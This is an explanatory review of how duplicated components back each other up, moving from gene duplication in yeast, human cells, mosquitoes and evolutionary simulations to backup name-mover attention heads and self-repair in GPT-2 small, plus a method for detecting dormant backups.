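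Very few mutations may have been enough to divide the ancestral protein's function between Vma3 and Vma11. The early Vma3 and Vma11 proteins differ from their common ancestor by 25 and 31 amino acids, respectively. The team introduced the most strongly conserved of these changes into the ancestral protein one at a time. One change from the Vma11 lineage abolished the ancestral protein's ability to replace Vma3, and one from the Vma3 lineage greatly reduced its ability to replace Vma11. The main results also held when the team substituted other plausible amino acids at uncertain positions in the reconstructed ancestors.

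The original study described six proteins in the ring, but later counts are higher. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* gives ten and *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* gives eight. The argument doesn't depend on the total, because the fungal ring has a single Vma11 in all three counts.

This is strong evidence that complementary losses made both copies necessary, but weaker evidence that the losses were neutral. Finnigan and colleagues found no sign that Vma11 had gained a new function, but acknowledged that specialization might have improved fitness. The mutation that stopped the ancestral protein from replacing Vma3 also made it a better replacement for Vma11. Escape from adaptive conflict could produce the same trade-off. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* describes neutrality as plausible for the pump and contrasts it with haemoglobin,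 the oxygen carrier in blood. Reconstructions suggest that haemoglobin's ancestors may have first formed pairs neutrally, but the next step, to groups of four, brought immediate benefits.

Joseph Thornton, one of the leaders of the pump study, told the Howard Hughes Medical Institute that such splits are probably widespread. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* has since reported at least eight other duplications that resemble the split between Vma3 and Vma11. The pattern could recur because the losses happen easily or because selection repeatedly favors it.

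### Compensation and dependence in yeast

In the pump, each copy needs the other because neither can take the other's place. A copy can also fail to work properly without its paralog. In *Gene duplication can impart fragility, not robustness*, Diss, Gagnon-Arsenault and colleagues (2017) looked for both compensation and this second kind of dependence in 56 pairs of yeast paralogs. They measured how strongly each of the 112 proteins bound its partners in normal cells and in cells lacking its paralog.

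To measure binding, the researchers split an enzyme that the yeast needed for growth and attached one half to each of two proteins. If the proteins bound each other, the halves came together and the colony grew. More binding produced a larger colony. The researchers made 5,688 comparisons between normal cells and cells with a deletion.

| Response to losing the paralog | Compensation: binding increases | Dependence: binding decreases |
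|---|---|---|
| Protein contacts affected | 91 | 137 |
| Pairs affected | 22 of 56 | 19 of 56 |
| Affected pairs in which only one copy responded | 19 of 22 | 14 of 19 |

Few pairs showed both responses. Compensation was usually one-sided, so a copy that could cover for its paralog often had no cover itself.

The compensating copies rarely became more abundant. The two copies seem to compete for the same partners, so the one that binds more weakly can take over when the other disappears. To test this, Diss and colleagues increased the amount of the weaker copy in five pairs and measured 79 of the stronger copy's contacts. A moderate excess significantly weakened 16 of them, and a large excess weakened 41. This kind of backup doesn't need to detect a loss, because it could already do the work and was blocked by its competitor.

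Dependence had a different cause. In dependent pairs, the two proteins were especially likely to bind each other. The dependent protein was usually the less abundant of the two, and its level fell further when its paralog was missing, apparently because it was less stable alone. Such pairs probably often descend from a protein that bound copies of itself, so the two proteins could bind each other as soon as the gene was duplicated. In support of this history, pairs that bind each other were more likely than other pairs to have a self-binding counterpart in fission yeast, whose lineage separated before the genome doubling.

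Duplication can therefore make an organism more fragile. A protein that binds to itself needs only one intact gene. If that gene is duplicated and the copies come to depend on each other, a harmful mutation in either one can disable the products of both. The classic models leave out such interactions.

It is less clear how often duplication raises the risk to the whole organism. The 56 pairs were suitable for the binding test and weren't a random sample, and weaker binding doesn't always harm the cell. Diss and colleagues also compared growth after gene deletions across the yeast genome. Where a small duplication had produced two proteins that bind each other, deleting one of their genes slowed growth more, on average, than deleting an unduplicated gene. Deleting a gene from a pair left by the genome doubling slowed growth slightly less than deleting an unduplicated gene. The result for small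 duplications fits the fragility account, but it would also appear if the genes in those pairs had been unusually important before duplication.

*Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast* (Dean, Davis and colleagues, 2008) measured growth after deleting one or both members of many duplicate pairs, and found substantial redundancy that had lasted about 100 million years. Kuzmin and colleagues (2020) studied 240 pairs by deleting a third gene along with one or both copies. If two copies back each other up, some effects of losing the third gene should appear only when both copies are missing. Such effects made up a large share of the interactions for about a third of the pairs and a small share for the rest.

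### Compensation in human cells

In humans, compensation between paralogs is much rarer. *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans* used CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at chosen sites, to disable the genes in 678 pairs, singly and together. In 42 pairs (6.2%), losing both genes harmed cells more than the effects of losing each one alone would predict. The study covered a colon cancer line and a line of relatively normal immune cells, and only 12 pairs compensated in both.

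The researchers then combined their results with four earlier screens, covering 19 cell lines in all. In a typical screen of one line, 3.6% of pairs compensated, compared with about 1.7% of random gene pairs. The share rose as more lines were tested, from 2–5% of pairs compensating in a single line to 10–14% compensating in at least one of ten. A removal test in one setting can therefore miss a backup that works in another.

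The corresponding figures in the study are about 30% in yeast and 11% in worms. Some of the gap may come from the methods, since the yeast experiments deleted genes, the worm experiments reduced their activity, and the human experiments used isolated cells. Biological differences may also contribute. Two early genome doublings left many vertebrate gene families with more than two members, so a third gene may compensate for the loss of a pair. Human paralogs may also have specialized in different types of cell. The screens have covered only about 6% of the roughly 80,000 human paralog pairs, so the overall rate could change.

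Evidence from whole animals shows that a backup can be incomplete. In mice that lack either *Rock1* or *Rock2*, the other gene partly compensates, but embryos that lack both die. The two genes aren't interchangeable. Losing either reduces the density of the small spines on certain brain cells, but only losing *Rock2* changes the shape of the spines.

Some human genes become more active when a paralog is lost. The protein made from *RPL22* normally causes the cell to destroy RNA from *RPL22L1*, so losing *RPL22* makes *RPL22L1* more active. In most of the yeast pairs, the surviving copy gained access to shared partners without becoming more active.

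The youngest gene pairs don't compensate for each other the most, even though they've had the least time to diverge. Pairs that compensated across many cell lines made up about 2.5% of pairs in most age groups, and more than 60% of these compensating pairs predate the split among jawed vertebrates over 445 million years ago. Many young copies were incomplete from the start. Among the youngest pairs, which arose within primates, only 48 of 186 matched along their full length, and the new copies were often active in few tissues.

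Cells switch off the X chromosome while making sperm, so a copy of an X-linked gene on another chromosome can supply a product that would otherwise run out. Three of 22 such pairs (13.6%) compensated across many cell lines, compared with none of the pairs formed by RNA copying from other chromosomes. The copies in these three pairs had become active in many tissues. Selection probably favoured them first for their role in sperm production, and they became wider backups later, though three pairs are few to generalize from.

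### Why partial overlap can last

As described earlier, one of two identical copies usually decays. Krakauer and Nowak (1999) add in *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes* that if one copy mutates faster than the other, selection removes it. The copies must differ in some way for their overlap in function to survive.

One such difference is pleiotropy, where a gene has more than one function. Suppose gene A does one job, while gene B does a second job and can also do A's job less well. Selection keeps B for its own job, so a mutation that destroys B completely is harmful even while A works. Only mutations that remove B's ability to cover for A without affecting its own job can accumulate freely. In Krakauer and Nowak's model, the backup lasts if these mutations are rarer than the ones that disable A.

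They might be rare if the shared job and the separate jobs depend on the same parts of the protein, as with the overlapping regulatory elements described earlier. If the jobs are entangled in this way, the same positions should change slowly in both copies. The human study found that this pattern was stronger in pairs that compensated across many cell lines than in other pairs, although the statistical support was modest (P = 0.045). The best predictors of compensation were activity in many tissues and similar protein sequences. Those findings also fit an explanation based on dosage, so they don't show whether entanglement or dosage matters more.

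Selection for the backup itself can also work if genes often fail during an organism's lifetime. Earlier, the advantage of a spare copy looked tiny because it helped only after a mutation. Krakauer and Nowak add errors in development, which can stop a gene's product from working even when the gene is intact. Let u be the mutation rate per copy and d the chance of such an error. The last of n copies is needed only when the other n − 1 fail, so selection can preserve all n if

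d^(n−1) > u.

If the mutation rate u is one in a million and the developmental error rate d is one in a hundred, selection can preserve three copies. A fourth would be needed only when the other three all fail, which happens once in a million cases, no more often than the fourth copy mutates. Where developmental errors are rarer than mutations, selection can't preserve even a second copy as a backup against those errors.

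### A division of labour reversed in mosquitoes

The insect genes *paired* and *gooseberry* come from a duplication at least 530 million years ago. In fruit fly embryos, *paired* becomes active first, in seven stripes, and embryos without it lack every other body segment. The *paired* gene then switches on *gooseberry*, which is active in 14 stripes and helps form part of each segment. Flies need both genes to survive. Beetles also need *paired* to form alternate segments, and the two genes become active in the same order in honeybees and milkweed bugs, so the division of labour is very old.

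Mosquitoes have no *paired* gene, although their close relatives still have it. Cheatle Jarvela, Trelstad and Pick (2020), in *Regulatory gene function handoff allows essential gene loss in mosquitoes*, searched 22 mosquito genomes without finding it. In the malaria mosquito *Anopheles stephensi*, *gooseberry* is active first in the early pattern typical of *paired* and then in its own later pattern.

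The team disabled *gooseberry* to test whether it had also taken over the function of *paired*. They crossed mosquitoes that each carried one disabled copy, so about a quarter of the offspring should have had no working copy. In 25% (± 3 percentage points) of the eggs, the larvae failed to hatch and lacked alternate segments, as fly embryos without *paired* do. No larvae from the control crosses showed this defect. In a quarter of the offspring, an embryonic marker of the segments also appeared in seven stripes instead of 14.

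The *gooseberry* gene probably gained the early pattern while *paired* was still present. The two genes then overlapped, so mosquitoes could lose *paired* without harm. Nobody has observed this intermediate stage, but an older experiment in fruit flies shows that it is feasible. When researchers put *gooseberry* under the control of *paired*'s regulatory elements, it corrected the segmentation defects of flies without *paired*. The two proteins had remained similar enough to do the same work, and the genes differed mainly in when and where they were active.

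This is a counterexample to the idea that such dependence can't be undone. Diss and colleagues describe the growth of protein networks through duplication as "non-reversible", but they compared present-day cells and didn't follow pairs over time. The mosquito case is compatible with the ratchet described earlier, in which reversal is possible but less likely than further loss. The division between *paired* and *gooseberry* appears to have lasted hundreds of millions of years before one lineage reversed it. The jewel wasp *Nasonia* seems to have undergone the opposite change, losing *gooseberry* while *paired* took on its pattern.

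How hard it is to reverse a division probably depends on what the copies have lost. *Gooseberry* needed a new pattern of activity, and Cheatle Jarvela and colleagues suggest that a change in what switches it on could have provided one, although they haven't identified the DNA responsible. Vma3 or Vma11 would have to regain a lost binding surface after accumulating many other changes. Some of those changes were harmful when Finnigan and colleagues introduced them one at a time into the ancestral protein, which suggests that they work only in combination. Undoing the original mutation might therefore no longer be enough. In mosquitoes, *gooseberry* now does both jobs and embryos without it die, so the reversal didn't leave a lasting backup.

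## Duplication in simulated gene networks and evolved neural controllers

Biologists infer most histories of duplicate genes, like that of *paired* and *gooseberry* in mosquitoes, by comparing living species. A computer simulation can record every mutation and rerun the same history under different conditions. In such simulations, researchers have duplicated parts of gene networks, self-copying programs and robot controllers, then let mutation and selection change the copies.

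### How the gene-network model works

In *The limits of subfunctionalization* (2007), Thomas MacCarthy and Aviv Bergman simulated ten genes whose products switch one another on and off. A table lists the effect of each product on each gene as +1 (activation), −1 (repression) or 0 (no link). Time runs in steps. A gene copy i switches on if

Σⱼ Wᵢⱼsⱼ > 0,

where Wᵢⱼ is the effect of product j on that copy, and sⱼ is 1 if the product is present and 0 if it is absent.

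Doubling the genome gives each gene a second, identical row in the table, making 20 rows for ten products. A product is present if either copy of its gene is on. Having both copies on has the same effect as having one on, so the duplication itself changes nothing.

From a fixed starting point, the network passes through a series of states until one repeats. This series is its phenotype. Stabilizing selection, which preserves an existing trait, is as strict as possible in the model because a mutant survives only if its series is identical to the ancestor's. A mutation can therefore change which copy makes a product, or which links activate it, as long as the same products appear at the same times.

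Each run followed 500 networks for 10,000 generations. Each mutation added or removed one link, and mutations occurred at a rate of 0.1 per network per generation. That amounts to about 1,000 mutations along a line of descent, or five for each of the 200 possible links, before selection removes the harmful ones.

MacCarthy and Bergman tracked the duplicates by comparing each copy's inputs with those of the ancestral gene. They counted a pair as subfunctionalized if each copy had lost some ancestral inputs and kept others, while the two together still had them all. They counted it as neofunctionalized if either copy had an input that the ancestor lacked. This definition of neofunctionalization is looser than the usual one, since a new input need not produce a new function. Under such strict selection, the pair's combined output cannot change.

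### Why the division of inputs declines

Under the DDC model, the share of subfunctionalized pairs should rise and then level off. In the simulations it rose quickly but then fell significantly below its peak, regardless of the initial density of links and whether the total number of links stayed the same or halved. New inputs kept accumulating before levelling off, and eventually most genes had them. Positive selection did not contribute, because every surviving mutant behaved the same as its ancestor.

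The decline occurs because a gene can exchange one input for another. Suppose products A and C always appear at the same times, and one gene copy has a single activating link, from A. A mutation can add an activating link from C, which raises the copy's total input from 1 to 2 whenever they are present, and another can then remove the link from A. Neither mutation affects how the copy works. If the other copy also loses its link from A, the pair no longer has all the ancestral inputs and stops counting as subfunctionalized, although it works as before.

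Such drift could make new functions possible. The exchange is neutral only while A and C coincide. If C later began to appear at other times, the gene would respond to it, and the network might do something new. The gene also now depends on C. But the simulations show only the change in wiring. No new function could appear in them, because selection eliminated every change in behaviour.

A single gene could exchange its inputs in the same way. MacCarthy and Bergman report no runs with unduplicated genes, so their results do not show how much duplication contributed to the accumulation of new inputs.

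Another of their experiments does show that a second copy makes it possible to lose links that are redundant only in combination. They started with networks in which removing any one link changed the phenotype, and allowed only deletions. The share of subfunctionalized pairs still declined from its peak in two of three conditions, because some links were redundant in this way. For example, a gene may have an activating link and a repressing link from two products that always appear together. The links cancel each other out, but losing either one alone can change when the gene is on.

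Duplication can allow a gene's wiring to be simplified in a way that was not possible with a single copy. One copy can lose its activating link first. It may then be off when it should be on, but the other copy supplies the product. Losing the repressing link restores the first copy's normal activity, and the second copy can then go through the same two steps. The order matters because an intact copy can supply a missing product but cannot cancel one that appears at the wrong time.

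Gene copies that divided their inputs seldom divided their activity. MacCarthy and Bergman also looked for pairs in which each copy was on at some time when the other was off. The median share of genes in such pairs did not exceed 8% in the standard runs and was lower than in runs without selection. In baker's yeast, 9–15% of the oldest duplicate pairs showed this pattern, no more than random pairings of the same genes would.

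These results rest on several simplifications. Genes are either on or off, and only the sign of their total input matters, which makes many changes neutral. The researchers also set the bias towards deletions so that the total number of links would stay constant or halve. If the total stays constant and the copies lose links they once shared, new links have to replace them. New inputs accumulated even when the total halved, but fewer did so when the bias towards deletions was stronger.

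### When an extra copy disturbs the network

The assumption that duplication has no immediate effect is also questionable. Wagner's *Genetic redundancy caused by gene duplications and its evolution in networks* (1996) used a model in which a second copy doubles a gene's influence on the genes it regulates. Posadas-García and Espinosa-Soto (2022) used a similar model in *Early effects of gene duplication on the robustness and phenotypic variability* to measure the immediate effects of duplication. They generated 1,000 networks, each with 12 regulatory genes and six genes whose activity defined the phenotype, and duplicated one randomly chosen regulator in each.

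When the researchers duplicated a gene, 58.8% of the networks kept their phenotype, compared with 41.3% when they added an unrelated gene. In the networks that withstood duplication, the share of single mutations with no effect on the phenotype rose slightly, from 82.3% to 84.1%, and the average number of new phenotypes within reach of one mutation fell from 17.8 to 15.7. The extra copy therefore gave some protection against mutations but initially made new phenotypes a little harder to reach. Over many generations, new phenotypes could instead become easier to reach, because a robust population can accumulate more genetic variation, but this experiment did not follow the networks for that long.

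### Which features of duplication help complex traits evolve

Lalejini, Wiser and Ofria (2017), in *Gene Duplications Drive the Evolution of Complex Traits and Regulation*, studied duplication under selection for new abilities. They used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. A program that performs a rewarded logic operation runs faster and so reproduces sooner.

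A duplication lengthens a program, introduces many changes at once and repeats instructions that already work. To separate these effects, the researchers varied what the mutation inserted. They ran each treatment 100 times in each of three environments. In one, nine logic operations were always rewarded. In the other two, one with four operations and one with nine, the operations switched at random between being rewarded and being punished, so a program had to sense the current conditions and regulate what it did.

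| Treatment | What it added to ordinary mutation | Final score compared with ordinary mutation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplication | A copy of a stretch of the program | Higher in all three environments |
| Scrambled duplication | The same instructions in random order | Higher in all three environments |
| Random block | Random instructions in one place | No higher in any environment |
| Blank block | Instructions that do nothing | No higher in any environment |
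| Scattered insertions | Random instructions throughout the program | No higher in any environment |
| Higher mutation rate | More insertions and deletions of single instructions | Lower in both changing environments, no higher in the constant one |

The advantage of duplication came from repeating instructions the program already contained; extra length and extra mutations did not help by themselves. The reported test statistics imply that a run with exact duplication would outscore a run with ordinary mutation about 94% of the time in the constant environment, 73% in the simpler changing environment and 85% in the harder one, counting each tie as half a win.

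In new runs, exact copies also did better than scrambled ones, but the corresponding figures were only 57%, 60% and 64%. A scrambled copy is unlikely to work as a backup, so much of the benefit probably comes from a supply of useful instructions rather than from protection against mutations.

The benefit also depended on a rule that programs could not shrink below 100 instructions. Without it, the mutations that duplicated and deleted stretches of code led many lineages to become short programs that copied themselves quickly but could not evolve complex operations. The experiment shows that duplication helped new abilities evolve, but Lalejini and colleagues did not examine whether the copies divided old functions or gained new ones.

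### Duplicated modules in robot controllers

Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues (2000), in *Duplication of Modules Facilitates the Evolution of Functional Specialization*, followed duplicated modules. They evolved small neural networks to control a simulated robot that had to find objects, pick them up, carry them to the edge of an arena and drop them outside. Each network took input from seven sensors and had four outputs, which controlled the speeds of the two wheels, picking up and releasing.

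A module consisted of an output unit, which determined the action, and a selector unit. Where two modules served the same output, the one with the more active selector took control at that moment. The researchers compared three designs:

- a network with one module's worth of connections per output and no possibility of adding more
- a network with two modules per output from the start, each with its own random weights
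- a network that started with one module per output and could duplicate each of them once, producing an exact copy

Random mutation changed the weights, and the 20 best of 100 networks reproduced in each generation. After 1,000 generations, the two designs with paired modules performed about equally well, and both outperformed the first design, which also had fewer connections.

The two designs differed in how the modules shared the work. Calabretta and colleagues tested whether control passed between modules depending on the robot's task, either finding and picking up an object or carrying and releasing it. They found a significant relationship in all ten runs with duplication, but in only five of ten with built-in pairs (Fisher's exact test on these counts gives P ≈ 0.03). The copies specialized, though usually only in part, and specialization brought no measurable gain in performance.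 Both designs may already have been close to the best possible score.

The researchers then traced one successful network back through its ancestors. Its left-wheel module was duplicated in generation 329. In generation 330, two mutations in a selector made control alternate between the copies, largely according to whether the robot was carrying an object. These mutations were neutral because the output units were still identical. In generation 331, a mutation changed one output weight in one copy from 4.04 to 4.67, and performance improved. Performance fell if the researchers restored the old value or gave the new value to both copies.

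One weight setting could therefore no longer work equally well in both situations. This resembles escape from adaptive conflict more than DDC, because the improvement came from adapting one copy to its own task. But the neutral change in control came first and made the improvement possible. Calabretta and colleagues think such neutral changes are less likely with built-in pairs, because their modules differ from the start and switching between them usually alters the robot's behaviour.

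They chose this lineage because its results were particularly clear, so it shows that the sequence can occur but not how often it does. They also describe the specialized state as locked in, but the simulation had no mutation that deleted a module, so it could not test whether selection would preserve both copies.

Attention heads resemble the built-in pairs in that they also start from different random weights. The robot's exact copies could diverge because a mutation changed one and left the other alone. Gradient descent does not do this by itself when the copies have identical roles.

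### Why Frank thinks genomes are overwired

In *Puzzles in modern biology. V. Why are genomes overwired?*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2017) extends the comparison to much larger networks. He calls genomes overwired because they have far more parts and connections than an engineer following classical control theory would use. For example, hundreds of genetic variants affect human height, and many kinds of molecule influence a single gene's activity. He proposes three possible causes.

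**Neutral accumulation.** Regulatory factors with very small effects spread by drift, much as in constructive neutral evolution. Selection then adjusts the rest of the network to their combined effect, so removing them becomes harmful. Frank expects this to happen more often in small populations and suggests testing the prediction by comparing closely related organisms with different population sizes.

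Suppose n factors influence a trait and each varies independently with variance σ². The trait's variance is nσ² if their effects add up, but σ²/n if the trait depends on their average, so averaging ten factors gives a tenth of the variance of one alone. Selection can favour extra factors because this averaging makes the trait more robust. Each factor then matters less, selection on it weakens, and it can decay until the organism needs the extra factors.

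When many connections each have a small effect on a trait, the trait can change gradually. This may help natural selection find a series of small improvements.

Frank's comparison with deep learning mainly concerns the third cause. Training can get stuck when no small change to the weights reduces the error, even though better settings exist elsewhere. He suggests that large, densely connected networks have more gradual routes to better settings, and that densely wired genomes adapt more easily for the same reason.

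This is an argument by analogy, without a simulation or new data to test it. MacCarthy and Bergman's results support one part of it by showing that new regulatory links can accumulate without being useful. The results do not show that networks become overwired, because the researchers controlled the total number of links. None of these experiments tested whether dense wiring makes genomes easier to improve.

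The evidence for robustness and decay is also thin. In *Robustness and complexity* (2023), Frank acknowledges that compelling biological examples are hard to find, and his best case comes from computer storage. Once engineers began spreading partly redundant data across several disks, a single disk failure mattered less, so they could use cheaper, less reliable disks.

Another difference is that genomes gain extra connections over many generations, whereas engineers usually fix a network's number of weights before training. Neutral accumulation depends on that history of additions, so it does not directly apply to a network of fixed size. Smoother paths to improvement could matter in both genomes and trained networks. In *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (2025), Frank writes that it is mostly unknown how similar biological and machine-learned circuits are.

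## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported the first known case of a language model compensating for lost parts. The researchers looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. When they removed the three heads that mainly supplied this name, the model's preference for it hardly changed, because other heads made up for the loss.

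### The task and its circuit

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it computes probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. A margin of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

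The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence and replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. All other heads kept their original outputs, so the change in the margin measured the head's direct effect. They then looked for the heads that influenced the ones they had found, and so on back to the input. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads and works in three main steps.

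1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Heads at the end of the sentence attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues call these name movers.

The three primary name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). On average they direct 59% of their attention to the correct name. To check that they copy names in general, the team passed the model's internal representations of various names through each head's output weights. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

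Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the correct name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers.

### How the backups came to light

The circuit contained several heads of each kind, so the researchers checked for name movers they had missed. They ablated all three known name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. They then repeated the search for direct effects in the ablated model and found a new set of heads writing the correct name.

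They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, choosing those that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%. They acknowledge that this cut-off was arbitrary. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like the primary name movers, two copy both names equally, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John".

Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond to the ablation. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, so they don't receive those heads' output. Head 10.0 is in a later layer, so removing it cannot affect them either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which varies the strength of 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, leaves 9.0 and 9.7 out of its test for this reason. The label "backup" therefore covers some heads whose behavior changes and others whose behavior stays the same while other parts of the network change.

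The list is probably incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model and compared the resulting margins, which should match if the circuit contains everything relevant. The margins matched for most choices of heads, but a search for the worst cases found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original margin.

The basic effect is well established. *ObserverBench* (2026) and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) both reproduce it by ablating whole groups of heads.

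### Copy suppression

Self-repair occurs when later components change in ways that offset part of the damage from an ablation. In this circuit, some of it comes from the negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this kind of suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

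The same mechanism operates in the indirect-object task. The primary name movers write "Mary", which leads the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 to attend to "Mary" and suppress it, though not enough to change the answer. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads attend about equally to the two names. They then suppress "Mary" less, and part of the lost margin returns.

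If a head's direct effect is x before the ablation and y afterwards, its share of the self-repair is

(y − x) / (the sum of the same difference over all later components).

By this measure, heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39% of the self-repair. They stop counteracting the name movers when there is less output to counteract, but they do not take over the name movers' work. Nothing suggests that training favoured them as backups. On ordinary text, copy suppression lowers the model's loss by preventing wrong repetitions.

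McDougall and colleagues examined the weights connecting primary and backup name movers and found that when a primary head writes a name, the backup heads attend to that name less. Without the primary head, they attend to the name more and copy it.

Researchers only partly understand what suppresses the backup heads. Most of the backups hardly changed when McDougall and colleagues removed the obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the name's logit, from the signal reaching the later heads. Some other part of that output must influence the backups, but the researchers did not identify it.

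### Removing both groups

In their work on conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues removed the two groups of heads separately and together by setting their outputs to zero. They used a single sentence template, on which the intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Separate damages added up | Damage when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
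| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, while for random sets of eleven heads the combined damage is about equal to the sum. With the primaries as A and the backups as B, the interaction formula given earlier yields 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, the positive value expected of a backup. About half of the margin remains without all eleven heads, so the model has other ways of favouring the correct name.

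Removing the eight backup heads does slightly more damage than removing the three primary heads, so damage alone would not show which group is the backup. The heads' direct contributions to the margin distinguish the two groups.

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact model | Direct contribution, primaries removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primaries | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
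| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The eight backups supply only about half of the compensation from attention heads. The rest comes from heads outside the list, including the negative name movers. This agrees reasonably well with McDougall and colleagues' figure of 39%, although the two groups used different ablations and sentences.

Head 10.6 is a backup that does change. In the intact model, it already gives 29% of its attention to the correct name but adds only 0.07 to the margin. When the primary heads are removed, it adds 0.21.

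The backups also respond gradually. Gong and colleagues weakened the primaries by a quarter, a half and three quarters before removing them completely. The backups' outputs grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15% respectively, so there is no sign of a switch that turns them on when the primaries fail.

### How a backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues' proof that a dormant backup can be undetectable in the intact model uses a small made-up network. Let q be 1 when the primaries are present and 0 when they are removed. Let b be the backup's activity, which is 1 normally and 0 after ablation, and let w be the change in logits that produces the right answer. The output is

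rest + [q + (1 − q)b] × w.

With the primaries present, q is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so neither ablating the backup nor slightly changing its activity has any effect. Another head with the same activity that does not appear in the formula would also show zero sensitivity and zero damage. Any method that scores heads from only these three measurements must therefore give both heads the same score.

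With the primaries removed, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. The backup supplies all of w, so the output is still complete, but ablating the backup now removes w. Ablating the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

The proof shows only that such a backup is possible. The backups in GPT-2 small, by contrast, already contribute to the margin in the intact model, and ablating one alone lowers the margin by 0.046 on average. The proof also covers only measurements of each head by itself, so a backup might still be found from where it attends or which other heads it is active with.

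### Scoring heads by how much their effect grows

Conditional co-ablation measures each head's effect with the primaries present and again with them removed, then takes the difference. Let z₀ be the intact model's logits, z(u) the logits after ablating head u, z(S) the logits after ablating the set S of primaries, and z(S,u) the logits after ablating both. The score is

score(u) = E[z(S) − z(S,u)] − E[z₀ − z(u)].

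E turns a change in all the logits into one number. If token i has probability pᵢ in the intact model and its logit changes by vᵢ, then

E[v] = Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ,

averaged over the test sentences. This gives more weight to likely tokens and ignores any shift that affects all logits equally, since such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For example, suppose the correct name has a probability of 0.5 and ablating a head lowers only that name's logit. If the logit drops by 0.2 with the primary heads present, E is 0.01. If it drops by 0.6 with them removed, E is 0.09, and the score is 0.08. A head with the same effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

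Gong and colleagues also prove that the growth in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, including joint interactions with two or three of them at once. Testing the head with one primary at a time would miss these joint interactions. The method takes 283 runs over the test sentences, plus the intact run, to cover the 141 heads other than the primaries.

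### How well the method finds the known backups

The researchers ranked the 141 heads by several methods and checked where Wang and colleagues' eight backups came in each ranking. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

| Ranking method | Removes the primaries? | AUC |
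|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | No | 0.603 |
| AtP* GradDrop, an importance estimate based on gradients | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head once the primaries are gone | Yes | 0.758 |
| Growth in the AtP* GradDrop estimate | Yes | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 |
| Being active together with the primaries | No | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name | No | 0.96 |

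AtP* GradDrop is the best standard importance measure that uses only the intact model, with an AUC of 0.665. Applying it both before and after the removal raises the AUC to 0.938, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions rather than from the choice of measure.

The last two rows show that information from the intact model can be enough. Both methods use something that the standard importance measures leave out, either which heads the candidate works alongside or what it attends to. The attention method also requires knowing that name movers attend to the correct name, and researchers would not know the equivalent fact about an unfamiliar circuit.

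Although the method has an AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight known backups are among its top eight heads, and five are among its top 15. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be backups that the original list left out.

The comparison is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the same three primaries. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list, without removing any heads, of five heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Three of them are on the original list. Conditional co-ablation identified these five with an AUC of 0.983, while ablating heads one at a time did no better than chance.

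### Does the result depend on which heads are removed?

The eight backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, rather than to the disturbance caused by removing any three heads. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most like the primaries in damage caused, change to the output and depth in the network. Using the 16 best matches in place of the primaries gave an average AUC of only 0.40.

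The model's normalization steps could also cause the backups' growth. They rescale the residual stream, so removing one head can amplify the other heads' contributions. When the researchers held this scaling fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983. Rescaling therefore explains little of the backups' response on this task, though it matters more for self-repair on general text.

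To test whether the response helps, the researchers removed the primaries and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the method's own top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread.

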